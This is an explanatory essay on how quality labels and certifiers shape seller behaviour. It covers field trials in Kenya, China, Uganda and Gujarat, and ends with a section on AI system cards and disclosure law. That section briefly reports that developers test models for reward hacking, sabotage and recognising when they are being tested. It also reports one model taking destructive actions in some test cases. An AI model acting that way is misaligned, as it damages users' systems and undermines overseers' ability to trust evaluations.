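| 50% | −$20 | $30 | −$20 |

If good seed costs 50 cents more, the shop switches to it once a quarter of its customers are informed. Everyone then gets good seed, including the people who never look at a packet. If good seed costs a dollar more, the shop keeps selling poor seed until 40 per cent of its customers are informed, and then stops selling seed. The informed customers lose nothing because they were already going to town, but the uninformed now have to go there too, and may get seed no better than before.

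Improving might well be expensive for a village shopkeeper. An expired packet can't be fixed, so the shopkeeper has to find a better supplier or throw stock away, and the research team heard that even authorised wholesalers sold packets with markers missing. Packets with every marker sold for about the same price as the others, so price gave sellers no reason to improve. But Hsu and Wambugu did not measure the cost of improving; they inferred that it was high after finding that sellers left and quality did not rise.

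Quality may also have stayed the same because too few buyers were informed. The researchers anticipated this and spent two or three days, rather than one, in two-thirds of the trained markets. Sellers there did not respond noticeably differently from sellers in the one-day markets, which is some evidence against this explanation, though even the longer campaign may have left most customers uninformed.

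### Maize that may contain a poison

Another Kenyan trial concerned maize for eating, where a trader can improve quality more cheaply. Moulds on maize can produce aflatoxin, a poison that can cause liver cancer after years of exposure. Aflatoxin is invisible, but damaged or discoloured kernels are more likely to contain it. As part of the randomised trial, which covered 90 rural markets in eastern Kenya, researchers ran a six-week campaign explaining this link. Sarah Kariuki and Jamleck Osiemo presented the results at a seminar in June, according to the Kenyan office of the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI Kenya, 2026).

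Three weeks after the campaign, maize looked better in the markets where the campaign had run. Customers checked kernels more often, and traders sorted slightly more to remove damaged ones. This fits Hsu and Wambugu's model, since picking out bad kernels takes some time but does not require a new supplier. Better-looking maize may still be unsafe, because appearance is only a proxy for the poison.

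Traders did not get a higher price for the better maize, and they sold less maize overall, mainly because they sold less of the poor kind. About two months later, when new maize had reached the markets, the effects had weakened. IFPRI Kenya reports the direction of these changes but not their size. Without a higher price, traders have reason to keep sorting only while customers keep checking. This may be why the researchers think lasting gains would need repeated campaigns or some other incentive.

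### A label that is hard to fake

Buyers may also understand a label but not believe it. In *Melons as Lemons*, Bai (2024) studied this problem in the watermelon markets of Shijiazhuang, a large Chinese city. Bai asked sellers and shoppers to pick out the sweeter melons without cutting them, then checked their choices with a sweetness meter. Only the sellers did better than chance. Yet each stall sold a single mixed pile at one price, and 98 per cent of households said no local seller was consistently better than the others.

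Bai recruited one watermelon seller in each of 60 markets for eight weeks in the summer of 2014. All agreed to sell separate premium and ordinary piles for the first two weeks, after which they could do as they liked. In 40 markets, assistants came each morning and marked the premium melons "premium watermelon". A lottery decided whether they used a sticker, which anyone can print, or cut the words into the rind with a laser machine that cost about $8,000. The sellers chose which melons to mark, and nobody tested the melons first, so neither label certified their quality.

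Shoppers already distrusted stickers. In an earlier survey, they would pay 23 per cent more for a melon with a laser label than for an ordinary one, but only 4.5 per cent more for one with a sticker, and that smaller difference could have been due to chance. Most of those who preferred the laser label said it was more credible because it was expensive and hard for a bad seller to copy.

The sellers with laser labels put sweeter melons in their premium piles than the sellers with stickers did, and their ordinary piles stayed as good as the market average. The sticker sellers' premium melons were not significantly sweeter than average, and their ordinary ones were worse. Some of these sellers had put stickers on everything except a few obviously bad melons. Watermelon profits were 30 to 40 per cent higher with laser labels than with no labels, but no higher with stickers.

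Some sellers in each group could also earn a bonus, worth about a day's profit, in any week when their premium melons passed two sweetness checks. After six weeks, Bai withdrew the bonus without warning. The laser sellers kept up the quality of their melons, but the sticker sellers' quality seemed to slip.

The household purchase diaries help explain the difference. From them, Bai estimated how likely shoppers thought it was that a seller could and would pick out sweet melons. They started at 24 per cent for a seller with laser labels and 4 per cent for one with stickers. In Bai's model, 62.5 per cent of a skilled seller's premium melons are sweet, compared with 30 per cent of anyone else's. After one sweet melon, a shopper who reasons correctly should therefore raise the 24 per cent to

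(0.24 × 0.625) / (0.24 × 0.625 + 0.76 × 0.30) ≈ 40 per cent.

The same sweet melon leaves shoppers' trust in a seller who uses stickers below 10 per cent. A seller who starts with so little trust would have to supply good melons for a long time before shoppers noticed, and may reasonably decide not to try.

A label can separate good sellers from bad ones in this way only if it costs more than a bad seller could earn by using it until buyers found out. Watermelon buyers find out when they eat the melon. With a credence good, buyers may never find out, so a bad seller could charge the premium for as long as an honest one and also save the expense of quality. An expensive label is then useful as a signal only if someone checks the product.

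The improvement did not last beyond the trial. A year later, Bai's team found 57 of the 60 sellers, and none was still separating melons by quality. The sellers had received the labels free, though shoppers didn't know that, and a single stall could not afford the machine. Bai calculates that recovering the cost would take close to 12 years, apparently counting all of an average stall's watermelon profit. If only the extra 30 to 40 per cent counts, it would take roughly 30 to 40 years. A larger business could spread the cost over far more melons, and the company that invented the machine later sold laser-marked watermelons in several Chinese cities.

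### Ratings for seed dealers in Uganda

In Uganda, where official certification was not much help to farmers, researchers created a new label from buyers' opinions. Van Campenhout, Nabwire and colleagues (2022) bought bags of maize seed from the dealers in their trial, and only 8 per cent of the bags had a sticker from an inspection agency (*Demand and supply factors constraining the emergence and sustainability of an efficient seed system*).

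The researchers asked farmers to score nearby dealers' seed on traits such as yield, germination and drought resistance, and turned the answers into a rating out of five. They showed farmers the ratings on a tablet and sent them again by text message before the planting season. Each dealer got a laminated certificate to hang in the shop. The back, meant for the dealer, compared the dealer's scores with the average for local rivals. The researchers did this twice, in a trial of 350 dealers and 3,500 farmers (Miehe and Van Campenhout, 2023, *Lifting quality constraints to agricultural technology adoption in the Ugandan market for maize seed*).

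Van Campenhout, Miehe and colleagues reported early results in *What changed when Ugandan farmers rated input quality and local vendor services*. They found that dealers in areas with ratings sold an average of 1,330 kg of improved seed in a season, compared with about 860 kg elsewhere. The share of farmers planting improved seed from a dealer was 62 per cent with ratings and 58 per cent without. Sales differed much more than use did, so some of the extra sales may have come from farmers who bought more seed each or from customers outside the sample. The sales figures also came from the dealers themselves.

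The ratings themselves rose. About 12 per cent of the first scores for seed quality were below three, compared with less than 5 per cent of the second. Most of the improvement came from dealers whose first scores were especially low. They may have improved because they were ashamed of their bad ratings, but very low scores tend to rise anyway, and the comparison was between earlier and later scores, not between rated and unrated dealers.

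A second part of the trial gives better evidence that dealers changed. The researchers also trained some dealers, chosen at random, to store and handle seed. Miehe, Sparrow and colleagues (2023), in *The (perceived) quality of agricultural technology and its adoption*, found that training had no clear effect by itself but was effective among dealers who also had ratings. Dealers with ratings also knew more about storage, whether or not they had been trained. It seems that many dealers could have learned to look after their seed but had little reason to until farmers could compare them. Miehe and Van Campenhout found that farmers with access to ratings were more likely to change shops, and concluded that dealers worked harder because they expected farmers to do so.

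It is less certain that the seed itself improved. Farmers in the rated areas harvested more after two seasons, but they were also more likely to plant improved seed instead of seed they had saved, which could raise harvests even if the seed in the shops was no better than before. Miehe and colleagues think the ratings worked mainly by making dealers try harder to signal quality and by restoring trust in the market.

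The Ugandan dealers had more to gain from improving than the Kenyan shopkeepers. A Ugandan dealer with a good rating could attract farmers from rival shops, including farmers who knew nothing about seed. A Kenyan shop that stocked only good packets could keep its informed customers, but the uninformed ones had no way to notice the change. This may be why the Ugandan dealers made more effort while some Kenyan shopkeepers gave up, though the trials differed in too many ways to be sure.

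### Would sellers respond to a label nobody reads?

These trials show that making quality easier to judge can change what sellers do within weeks or months. The checks took little effort. Kenyan farmers only had to read a date and send a text message, and Ugandan farmers only had to look at a star rating.

But in every trial the researchers made sure that buyers saw the information, by going door to door, speaking at village meetings, sending text messages or putting the label on the fruit itself. The trials therefore cannot show whether a producer improves because it fears a regulator or a reporter, or because it wrongly believes that buyers read its disclosures. The Kenyan seed sticker was close to an unread disclosure before the campaign began. It had been compulsory since 2018, but in the comparison markets only 18 per cent of households said they could check the quality of their seed,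 and more than two-fifths of packets still lacked a marker.

The sellers were also very small. A village shop can stop selling seed and carry on selling soap. A large manufacturer that has built a factory for one product cannot leave the market so easily, and it can spread the cost of better quality, or of a credible label, over millions of sales. Both differences make improvement more likely than exit. But a large company may face less competition than a fruit stall, and its customers may have no other seller to buy from.

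Finally, buyers in most of these trials could learn something about quality by using the product. They could taste whether a melon was sweet, and they could see how a maize crop turned out within months, although the harvest also depended on rain. The exception is aflatoxin. Its victims may fall ill years later and never connect the illness with a particular sack of maize, so a trader who stops sorting kernels will not hear about it from them.

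## When do certificates and labels fail to report true quality?

Teaching Kenyan farmers to check seed packets was worthwhile because the packets with every marker contained slightly better seed. If good and bad packets had carried the same markers, checking would not have helped farmers or given sellers a reason to heed the markers. A label rewards good producers only if its issuers give it to the right ones, and issuers are often paid by the producers they judge.

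### Who pays the certifier

Buyers could pay for tests themselves, but copying other buyers is cheaper. Dranove and Jin give the example of a well-reviewed restaurant with a long queue outside. People who see the queue can choose the restaurant without buying a guidebook. Selling quality information to the public is therefore a hard way to make money, and many certifiers charge sellers instead.

American companies that issue bonds choose and pay their own rating agencies, so an agency that rates harshly may lose a company's next bond to a rival. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people blamed this arrangement for overly generous ratings. The agencies' defenders reply that agencies try not to change ratings with every swing in the economy, and that this policy would also make them slow to downgrade. Smaller businesses have the same incentive to be lenient. Dranove and Jin cite Hubbard's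 point that a car exhaust inspector may pass a failing car if a reputation for easy passes brings in customers.

Charging buyers for certification creates other problems. Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out that when sellers pay, buyers suspect that a seller without a certificate has something to hide, but when buyers pay, they learn nothing from a missing certificate. Stahl and Strausz also find that a certifier who sells to buyers has an incentive to keep the market opaque, presumably because buyers who already know the quality don't need a report.

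### A certificate that tells buyers nothing

A certifier can mislead buyers by lying, but it may also profit from telling the truth while revealing very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that, under some conditions, a certifier without competitors profits most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and can still collect a large share of the gains from trade.

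Suppose each of the four makers of water filters from the earlier example, whose filters are worth $40, $30, $20 and $10, sells one filter and cannot prove its quality on its own. Buyers therefore pay the average, $25, for any of them. A certifier then offers a certificate to any firm that pays $15, whatever its filter is worth. Buyers now assume that a filter without a certificate is the worst of the four.

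All four firms pay the $15 fee. Buyers learn nothing from a certificate that every firm has, so they still pay $25 for a filter, and each firm keeps $10. A firm that refused to pay the fee would also get $10, because buyers would assume its filter was D's. At a fee of $14.99, certifying would be the better choice by one cent. The certifier collects $60 without giving buyers any information, and each firm is $15 worse off than before the certifier arrived.

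The certifier would earn less by publishing each filter's exact value for a flat fee. D would not pay, because publication would only confirm that its filter is the worst. The other three would pay a $10 fee, for a total of $30. If the fee were $15, C would drop out too, and the total would still be $30.

However, *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that a certifier can earn the maximum with full disclosure if it charges more for better results instead of a flat fee.

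| What buyers learn | What firms pay | Certifier's income |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value | $10 each from A, B and C | $30 |
| Nothing | $15 each from all four | $60 |
| Exact value | $30 from A, $20 from B, $10 from C | $60 |

After 2008, American regulators and politicians proposed that rating agencies charge flat fees in advance, so that the agencies could not profit by selling better ratings. But in Pollrich and Strausz's model, where certifiers never lie, a flat fee gives a monopoly certifier a reason to publish less information. This loss does no economic harm in the model, because every product still sells.

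That is true only because quality is fixed in their model. With the empty certificate, a firm gets $25 for any filter, so D gains nothing by making a better one. In *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries*, Albano and Lizzeri let producers choose their quality and found that a monopoly certifier gives noisy signals. Dranove and Jin note that sellers then invest less in quality than they would if buyers had full information for free.

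Real certifiers usually reveal more than the one in Lizzeri's model. Credit rating agencies, for example, use about twenty grades. One reason may be that sellers will pay for an empty certificate only if buyers assume the worst of anyone without it, and many people in Jin, Luca and Martin's laboratory game did not assume the worst. If buyers treated an uncertified filter as average, it would sell for $25, and nobody would pay $15 for an empty certificate.

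### Competition and reputation

A second certifier could break up the scheme by offering to prove A's quality for $20. A would keep $20 instead of $10, and the average of the other three would fall to $20. B would then want proof too, and the unraveling would start again. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full revelation.

But competition also lets sellers shop for the best result. Suppose two honest certifiers each misjudge a filter's value by $5, independently and with equal chances of being too high or too low, so that each is right on average. If a firm applies to both and publishes only the higher valuation, that valuation will be $5 too high three times out of four and $5 too low the fourth, an average exaggeration of $2.50. With three certifiers, the average exaggeration rises to $3.75. Dranove and Jin report that economists have found this exaggeration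 in models where every agency is unbiased.

Reputation does not reliably keep certifiers accurate either. Honest certifiers also make mistakes, so buyers may take a long time to tell error from favouritism. Dranove and Jin describe a model by Benabou and Laroque in which certifiers first build a reputation for accuracy and then exploit it. In another model, by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, certifiers inflate ratings more when more buyers take ratings at face value. The problem is worse for credence goods, because buyers may never discover that a certificate was wrong. Sellers, however, will know which certifiers are lenient, and they choose which one to hire.

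A good certifier can issue a vague certificate. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, argue that a very precise certificate can leave the market less informed, because the certifier charges so much for it that some sellers go without. They note that only about half of American municipal bonds have a credit rating, whereas Energy Star, a simple mark for efficient appliances, has reached 96 per cent of the American dishwasher market. But bonds and dishwashers differ in many other ways, and a mark on 96 per cent of dishwashers can do little more than identify the worst few. When the law compels every seller to disclose, the standard doesn't have to be easy to attract them. The compulsory EnergyGuide label for large appliances, for example, gives exact energy use, as Harbaugh and Rasmusen point out in *Coarse Grades*.

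### Changing how auditors are paid in Gujarat

The best evidence on certifiers' incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator.

Under the original system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator, the only official reader of the reports, considered them so unreliable that it hardly reviewed them.

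Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. A lottery put about half of the plants under new rules for two years.

| | Original system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A lottery |
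| Who paid the auditor | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of readings |

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced visits to some plants under the original system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the pipes and chimneys.

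Under the original system, auditors often reported that plants met the legal limits when they did not. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7 per cent of plants above the limit, while the engineers found 59 per cent above it. Auditors placed 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, a range that is legal but not suspiciously low, while the engineers found only 19 per cent there. Across all pollutants, auditors overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points.

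Under the new system this overstatement fell by roughly 80 per cent, to about 5 points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so better auditors do not explain the drop. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still reported 39 per cent of plants as just under the particle limit, compared with 14 per cent in the engineers' readings.

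Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than the comparison group's. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the fall as 28 per cent. Most of the fall was in water pollution. Its size depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings. They believe the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations and other samples from them were also far above average.

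The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Plants that were already fairly clean did not respond, and the improvement came from the dirtiest.

The regulator's enforcement habits explain this pattern. When its inspectors found a plant polluting at less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 per cent. Honest audits made the regulator more likely to learn about any given violation, but only the worst polluters faced a high risk of these penalties.

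Nobody who bought cloth from these mills received an audit report. The plants responded to a reader who could shut them down, which strongly supports the idea that producers improve when somebody with power reads the reports. Their response is not evidence that they would react to an accurate report sent only to customers or to a regulator that never punished anyone.

### Seals that attract the wrong sellers

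A certifier that treats every applicant equally can still attract the worst sellers. A dubious online shop may badly need a seal to reassure customers, while a famous one has little need of it. If the checks are easy to pass, the least trustworthy shops will be the most likely to seek the seal and get it.

TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices and let certified sites display its seal. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* argued that TRUSTe and similar bodies issued seals without much verification. It checked more than 500,000 popular sites against safety data from the service SiteAdvisor. According to Edelman's summary, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, 5.4 per cent of the sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the rest. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site therefore had reason to trust it less if it displayed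 the seal.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected this conclusion, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful site had to change something first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's figures, since a certifier can turn away 12 per cent of applicants and still accept many bad ones. Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

A better objection is that the two organisations measured different things. TRUSTe's standards covered whether a site let people make an informed choice about their personal data, and a site could meet them and still be unsafe in other ways. But few visitors would have made that distinction when they saw a seal with the word "trust" in it.

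A rewritten privacy policy, like a sticker on a watermelon, costs a dishonest seller no more than an honest one. The certifier can change this by requiring sites to prove how they behave, but checking behavior is more expensive than checking a policy.

### Grades that are too generous or too erratic

Restaurants do not choose their government inspectors, so inspectors have no customers to lose by being strict. Their grades can drift away from quality all the same. Ho, in *Fudging the nudge*, studied more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places, concentrating on San Diego and New York. (Ho later led the re-examination of the Los Angeles grades.)

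In San Diego, nearly every restaurant got an A, so diners learned no more from the grade than the buyers of the certified filters did from the certificate. A restaurant comfortably within the A range also had nothing to gain by cleaning further, since its grade would stay the same. The numerical scores behind the grades were fairly consistent from one inspection to the next, so San Diego had useful information but lost most of it when it turned the scores into letters.

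New York's restaurant grades, by contrast, varied widely, but a restaurant's score in one year was a poor guide to its cleanliness later. If a score depends largely on which inspector comes and on what day, a restaurant has less reason to invest in hygiene, because a dirty kitchen may get a better grade than a clean one.

Ho thinks New York's complicated criteria were a likely cause, since inspectors had more rules to interpret and more chances to disagree. This is plausible, but the two cities differ in other ways too. Disputes over grades also took up New York inspectors' time, leaving less for restaurants that posed greater health risks.

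### Better scores from easier cases

An accurate score can also reward the wrong behaviour. New York and Pennsylvania introduced public report cards for hospitals and doctors in the early 1990s. A natural measure is the share of patients who die, but a hospital can lower it by treating healthier patients.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 people a year. Eighty are ordinary patients with a 1 per cent risk of death, and 20 are very ill, with an 11 per cent risk. On average three die, a rate of 3 per cent. If the surgeon turns away ten of the very ill, an average of 1.9 of the remaining 90 die, a rate of 2.1 per cent. The published rate falls by almost a third, though the surgeon is no more skilful and ten people who need an operation do not get one.

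The usual remedy is to adjust the score for how ill the patients were. With a perfect adjustment, the surgeon in this example would gain nothing by refusing the sickest patients, because the number of deaths was what we would expect from the patients treated, both before and after. But surgeons can see things about a patient that do not appear in the records, so refusing patients who look sicker than their records suggest will still improve a surgeon's adjusted score.

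Dranove and Jin cite a 2003 study by Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite as evidence that report cards may have encouraged hospitals to avoid the sickest patients and left consumers worse off. Chance can also make report cards misleading, because deaths are rare and a small hospital's death rate can jump without any change in its care.

Producers that turn no customers away may still be tempted to neglect some of them when a label reports an average. Dranove and Jin describe work by Glazer and colleagues on health insurers that publish their members' average satisfaction. Such an insurer has a reason to improve preventive services, which most members use, and to spend little on cancer care, which few members need in a given year. A producer may also move money from qualities that the label leaves out to those it includes. For example, a water utility could spend its budget on the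 contaminants in its yearly report and neglect the rest.

### Labels that sellers fill in themselves

Many labels involve no certifier. A developer who lists an app in Apple's App Store, for example, fills in a privacy label stating what data the app collects. The label may be wrong because the developer lied or because the developer never found out what third-party advertising software in the app was collecting. An outsider can install the app and record what it sends, though this takes technical skill and has to be repeated after an update. Finding out what the company does with the data afterwards is much harder.

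The unchecked stickers in Bai's watermelon trial also did not reliably indicate sweetness, but shoppers barely trusted them. A false label does more harm when buyers believe it, and they may well believe one shown in the same official format beside every product.

### When certification makes a market worse

An inaccurate certificate can do harm even if it is free and never certifies a bad product as good. *Welfare Effects of Certification under Latent Adverse Selection* (Creane, Jeitschko and Sim, 2019) studies markets that work reasonably well without certification because most products are good.

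Suppose ten firms each make one filter. Eight make good filters, which cost $7 to produce and are worth $10 to a buyer. Two make useless ones that cost nothing to produce. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they pay the average value, $8. The firms that make good filters earn a profit of $1 each and stay in business. Each good filter is worth $3 more than it costs to produce, so the total gain is $24.

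Now suppose firms can take a free test that never passes a useless filter but fails half of the good ones. The four firms that pass can charge $10. The six without a certificate include four good firms and two bad ones, so their filters are worth $6.67 on average. That is less than a good filter costs to make, so the four good firms that failed close down. The total gain falls from $24 to $12, even though every certificate was correct.

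An accurate test can have the same effect if it is expensive. When some good firms buy it, the average quality of uncertified firms falls until the remaining good firms can't cover their costs. Creane and colleagues find that most of the harm comes from this change in the uncertified market, not from the money spent on tests. In their model, a free and perfect test always helps because the best products then go to the people who value them most.

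Firms in the model cannot improve their filters, so it leaves out the main benefit people hope to get from certification. If certification leads bad firms to make better filters, the gain could outweigh the loss. The harm is also most likely where the market was already working. Where buyers' suspicion has driven out good sellers, an imperfect certificate may bring some of them back.

### What kept auditors honest

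The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each one mattered. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. If the regulator had only raised the fee, auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing figures. If it had only re-checked some readings, plants would still have preferred to hire lenient auditors. Choosing auditors by lottery would have stopped plants from acting on that preference, but an auditor paid less than the measurements cost would still have been tempted to skip them.

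The timing gives some evidence that pay mattered. When the researchers began to reward accuracy at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the original system. The researchers did not randomise the bonus, so something else may have changed that January, but the jump is hard to explain otherwise. The evidence that re-checks mattered is weaker. Audit firms whose clients had recently had a re-check reported more accurately at plants under the original system, perhaps because they realised that engineers might visit those plants too.

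Inspectors in San Diego were independent of the sellers and still gave nearly everyone an A, so independence was not enough. Inspectors also need to be checked. Dranove and Jin mention that many American motor vehicle departments test exhaust inspectors anonymously, and they ask who would then check the departments. The checking has to stop somewhere, and it probably works best if the last checker is someone who would suffer from a false result.

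Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the Gujarat system cost about $1,300 a plant and brought about $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. According to 3ie, which helped to fund the research, the regulator approved changes to the audit scheme in 2012 and cited the study in its revised rules of January 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor officials can choose who visits which plant. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could weaken if the people re-checking the audits began to collude with the auditors.

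All of this depended on being able to repeat the measurement. Engineers could sample the same chimney with the same equipment, usually within two weeks of the auditor, and a large difference between the results was good evidence that the auditor had made up a reading. It is much harder to pay for accuracy or punish false reports when two experts can honestly reach different answers, as New York's restaurant inspectors often seem to have done.

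## What do AI system cards and safety labels disclose?

The engineers in Gujarat could check an auditor's figure by sampling the same chimney. Outsiders can similarly check some of the results in an AI system card by running a published test on the same model and comparing scores. But system cards also contain developers' opinions, such as that a model poses very little risk, which nobody can confirm by repeating a measurement.

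### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues proposed the model card in 2019, while at Google. They then took the idea to Hugging Face, which made the card a standard file for models on its site, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The site's template has sections on bias, risks and limitations, but developers can leave them out.

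Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models there in January 2026. All but two had a card, and about three-quarters had some safety information. The second figure makes disclosure look better than it is, because the researchers looked for words from a government list of AI risks, which is an easy test to pass. Safety sections often held only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with nothing on what the developer had tested or how the model had failed.

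More popular models did not have fuller safety documentation. What mattered was which company had made the model, so developers seem to follow their own habits rather than pressure from the people who download their work. (All 500 models were popular, however, which makes this a weak test of whether popularity matters.)

The documents for the largest commercial models have become much longer. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has 244 pages, according to hugobowne's *Overview*, an unofficial guide. A system card covers the model and the filters, monitoring and instructions that the developer puts around it, because customers depend on those too.

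### Inside one system card

In February 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a large language model. It starts with what the model can do, such as write software, work through long documents and do financial analysis. These are the results customers are most likely to want, and they help sell the product.

Even a plain test score can need correcting. Anthropic later revised the card because answers to some of the test problems had leaked. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran 11 problems, the model still got eight right. An outsider would have struggled to find this error from the published score alone.

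The card also covers safeguards, including new and harder tests of them. In such tests, the developer typically sends the model harmful requests and counts how often it complies. Anthropic also tested how the model treats vulnerable users, whether it is honest, and whether it stays safe when it carries out tasks on its own.

Another part concerns alignment, meaning whether a model tends to do what its developer and users intend. Anthropic looked for reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing what the task was for. It also tested whether the model could sabotage work and whether it could tell that it was being tested. The ability to recognise a test weakens the other results, because a model that has it might behave well only during tests.

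Dangerous-capability tests assess whether a model could help someone cause a disaster, for example by building a biological weapon. Developers compare the results with thresholds in their own safety policies. If a result exceeds a threshold, the policy requires the developer to strengthen safeguards or withhold the model.

Developers usually publish a system card after they have decided to release the model. Anthropic made an exception with Mythos Preview, publishing the card but holding the model back from general sale. It stated in the card that its safety policy had not required this, so a reader who knew only the thresholds and the test results would have wrongly predicted a general release.

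### Test results and conclusions

Suppose a developer sends a model 200 requests for help with a cyberattack, and the model complies with three. The rate of 1.5 per cent is a test result, and experts who agree on it could still disagree about whether the risk is low. To conclude that it is, the developer must also judge whether its testers tried as hard as a real attacker would, whether its filters would catch the three failures, and how much damage an attacker could do with the answers.

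Anthropic's recent conclusions about alignment are of this kind. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 puts the model's alignment risk at very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from the following month, relies partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose risk Anthropic had already judged to be very low. Anthropic found Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5 and saw no new worrying tendencies. A reader needs the evidence on Fable 5 as well to check that reasoning.

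Some readers of these cards do not accept their conclusions. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic again called the overall alignment risk very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi argues that capabilities are improving faster than alignment techniques, so the risk will probably keep rising, and that the lack of a disaster so far is only modest evidence of safety. No test in the card can settle this, and "very low" is hard to disprove because it has no number attached.

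A developer can judge a model riskier even when its test results improve. According to hugobowne's guide, Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.8 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for a model two generations earlier, yet Anthropic considered it the model with the greatest alignment risk so far. A more capable model can do more harm when it goes wrong. The failure rate fell by a factor of about 31, so the expected harm from the same number of uses would have risen if each failure did more than about 31 times as much damage.

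Water reports and AI system cards both include measurements and standards to judge them by. A water utility uses an established laboratory method and a legal limit set by the government. But an AI developer usually chooses the tests, runs most of them, sets the thresholds and decides what the results mean.

### What California requires

Until recently, developers published all this voluntarily. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the act's text.

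The act applies to "frontier developers", which are those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| Duty | Who has it | Who sees the information |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions | All frontier developers | The public |
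| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large developers | The public |
| Publish a safety framework and review it every year | Large developers | The public |
| Send summaries of the risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months | Large developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services or, for imminent danger, another suitable authority |

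A developer can use a system card to publish the required facts and summaries, which it must do by the time it releases a model or a substantially modified version of one. It may remove trade secrets and details that would threaten security, but where possible it must describe the kind of information it removed and why. It must keep the full version for five years.

These duties leave out much of what a customer would want to know. A developer could comply fully without publishing how often its chatbot gives bad medical advice. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

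The act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds. This exception probably protects most conclusions such as "very low risk", but a made-up test result would be much harder to defend.

Large developers must also follow their own safety frameworks, so these once-voluntary promises are now legally binding. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An AI developer may find it safer to promise less, as makers of water filters do when they fear a lawsuit.

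The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, late amendments cut it from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The act bans all frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause mentions only large ones.

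A fine this small would rarely make cheating unprofitable by itself. If the attorney general sued a developer for lying about catastrophic risk, the developer might lose much more in business and reputation, but that depends on customers and investors hearing about the case.

### What Europe and New York require

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and regulators have been able to penalize violations since 2 August 2026. Developers must document how they trained and tested their models. This documentation is mainly for officials, who can ask to see it, and for companies that build products on the models. Developers of the most powerful models, which the act presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also assess and reduce serious risks.

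Little of this has to reach the public. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe one clear exception, a public summary of the data that the developer used for training, which must follow an official template. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which encourages them to consider publishing more. Of the 13 companies in the Index, seven had signed the whole code and xAI had signed part of it. (Rishi Bommasani, who leads the Index, also helped to write the code.)

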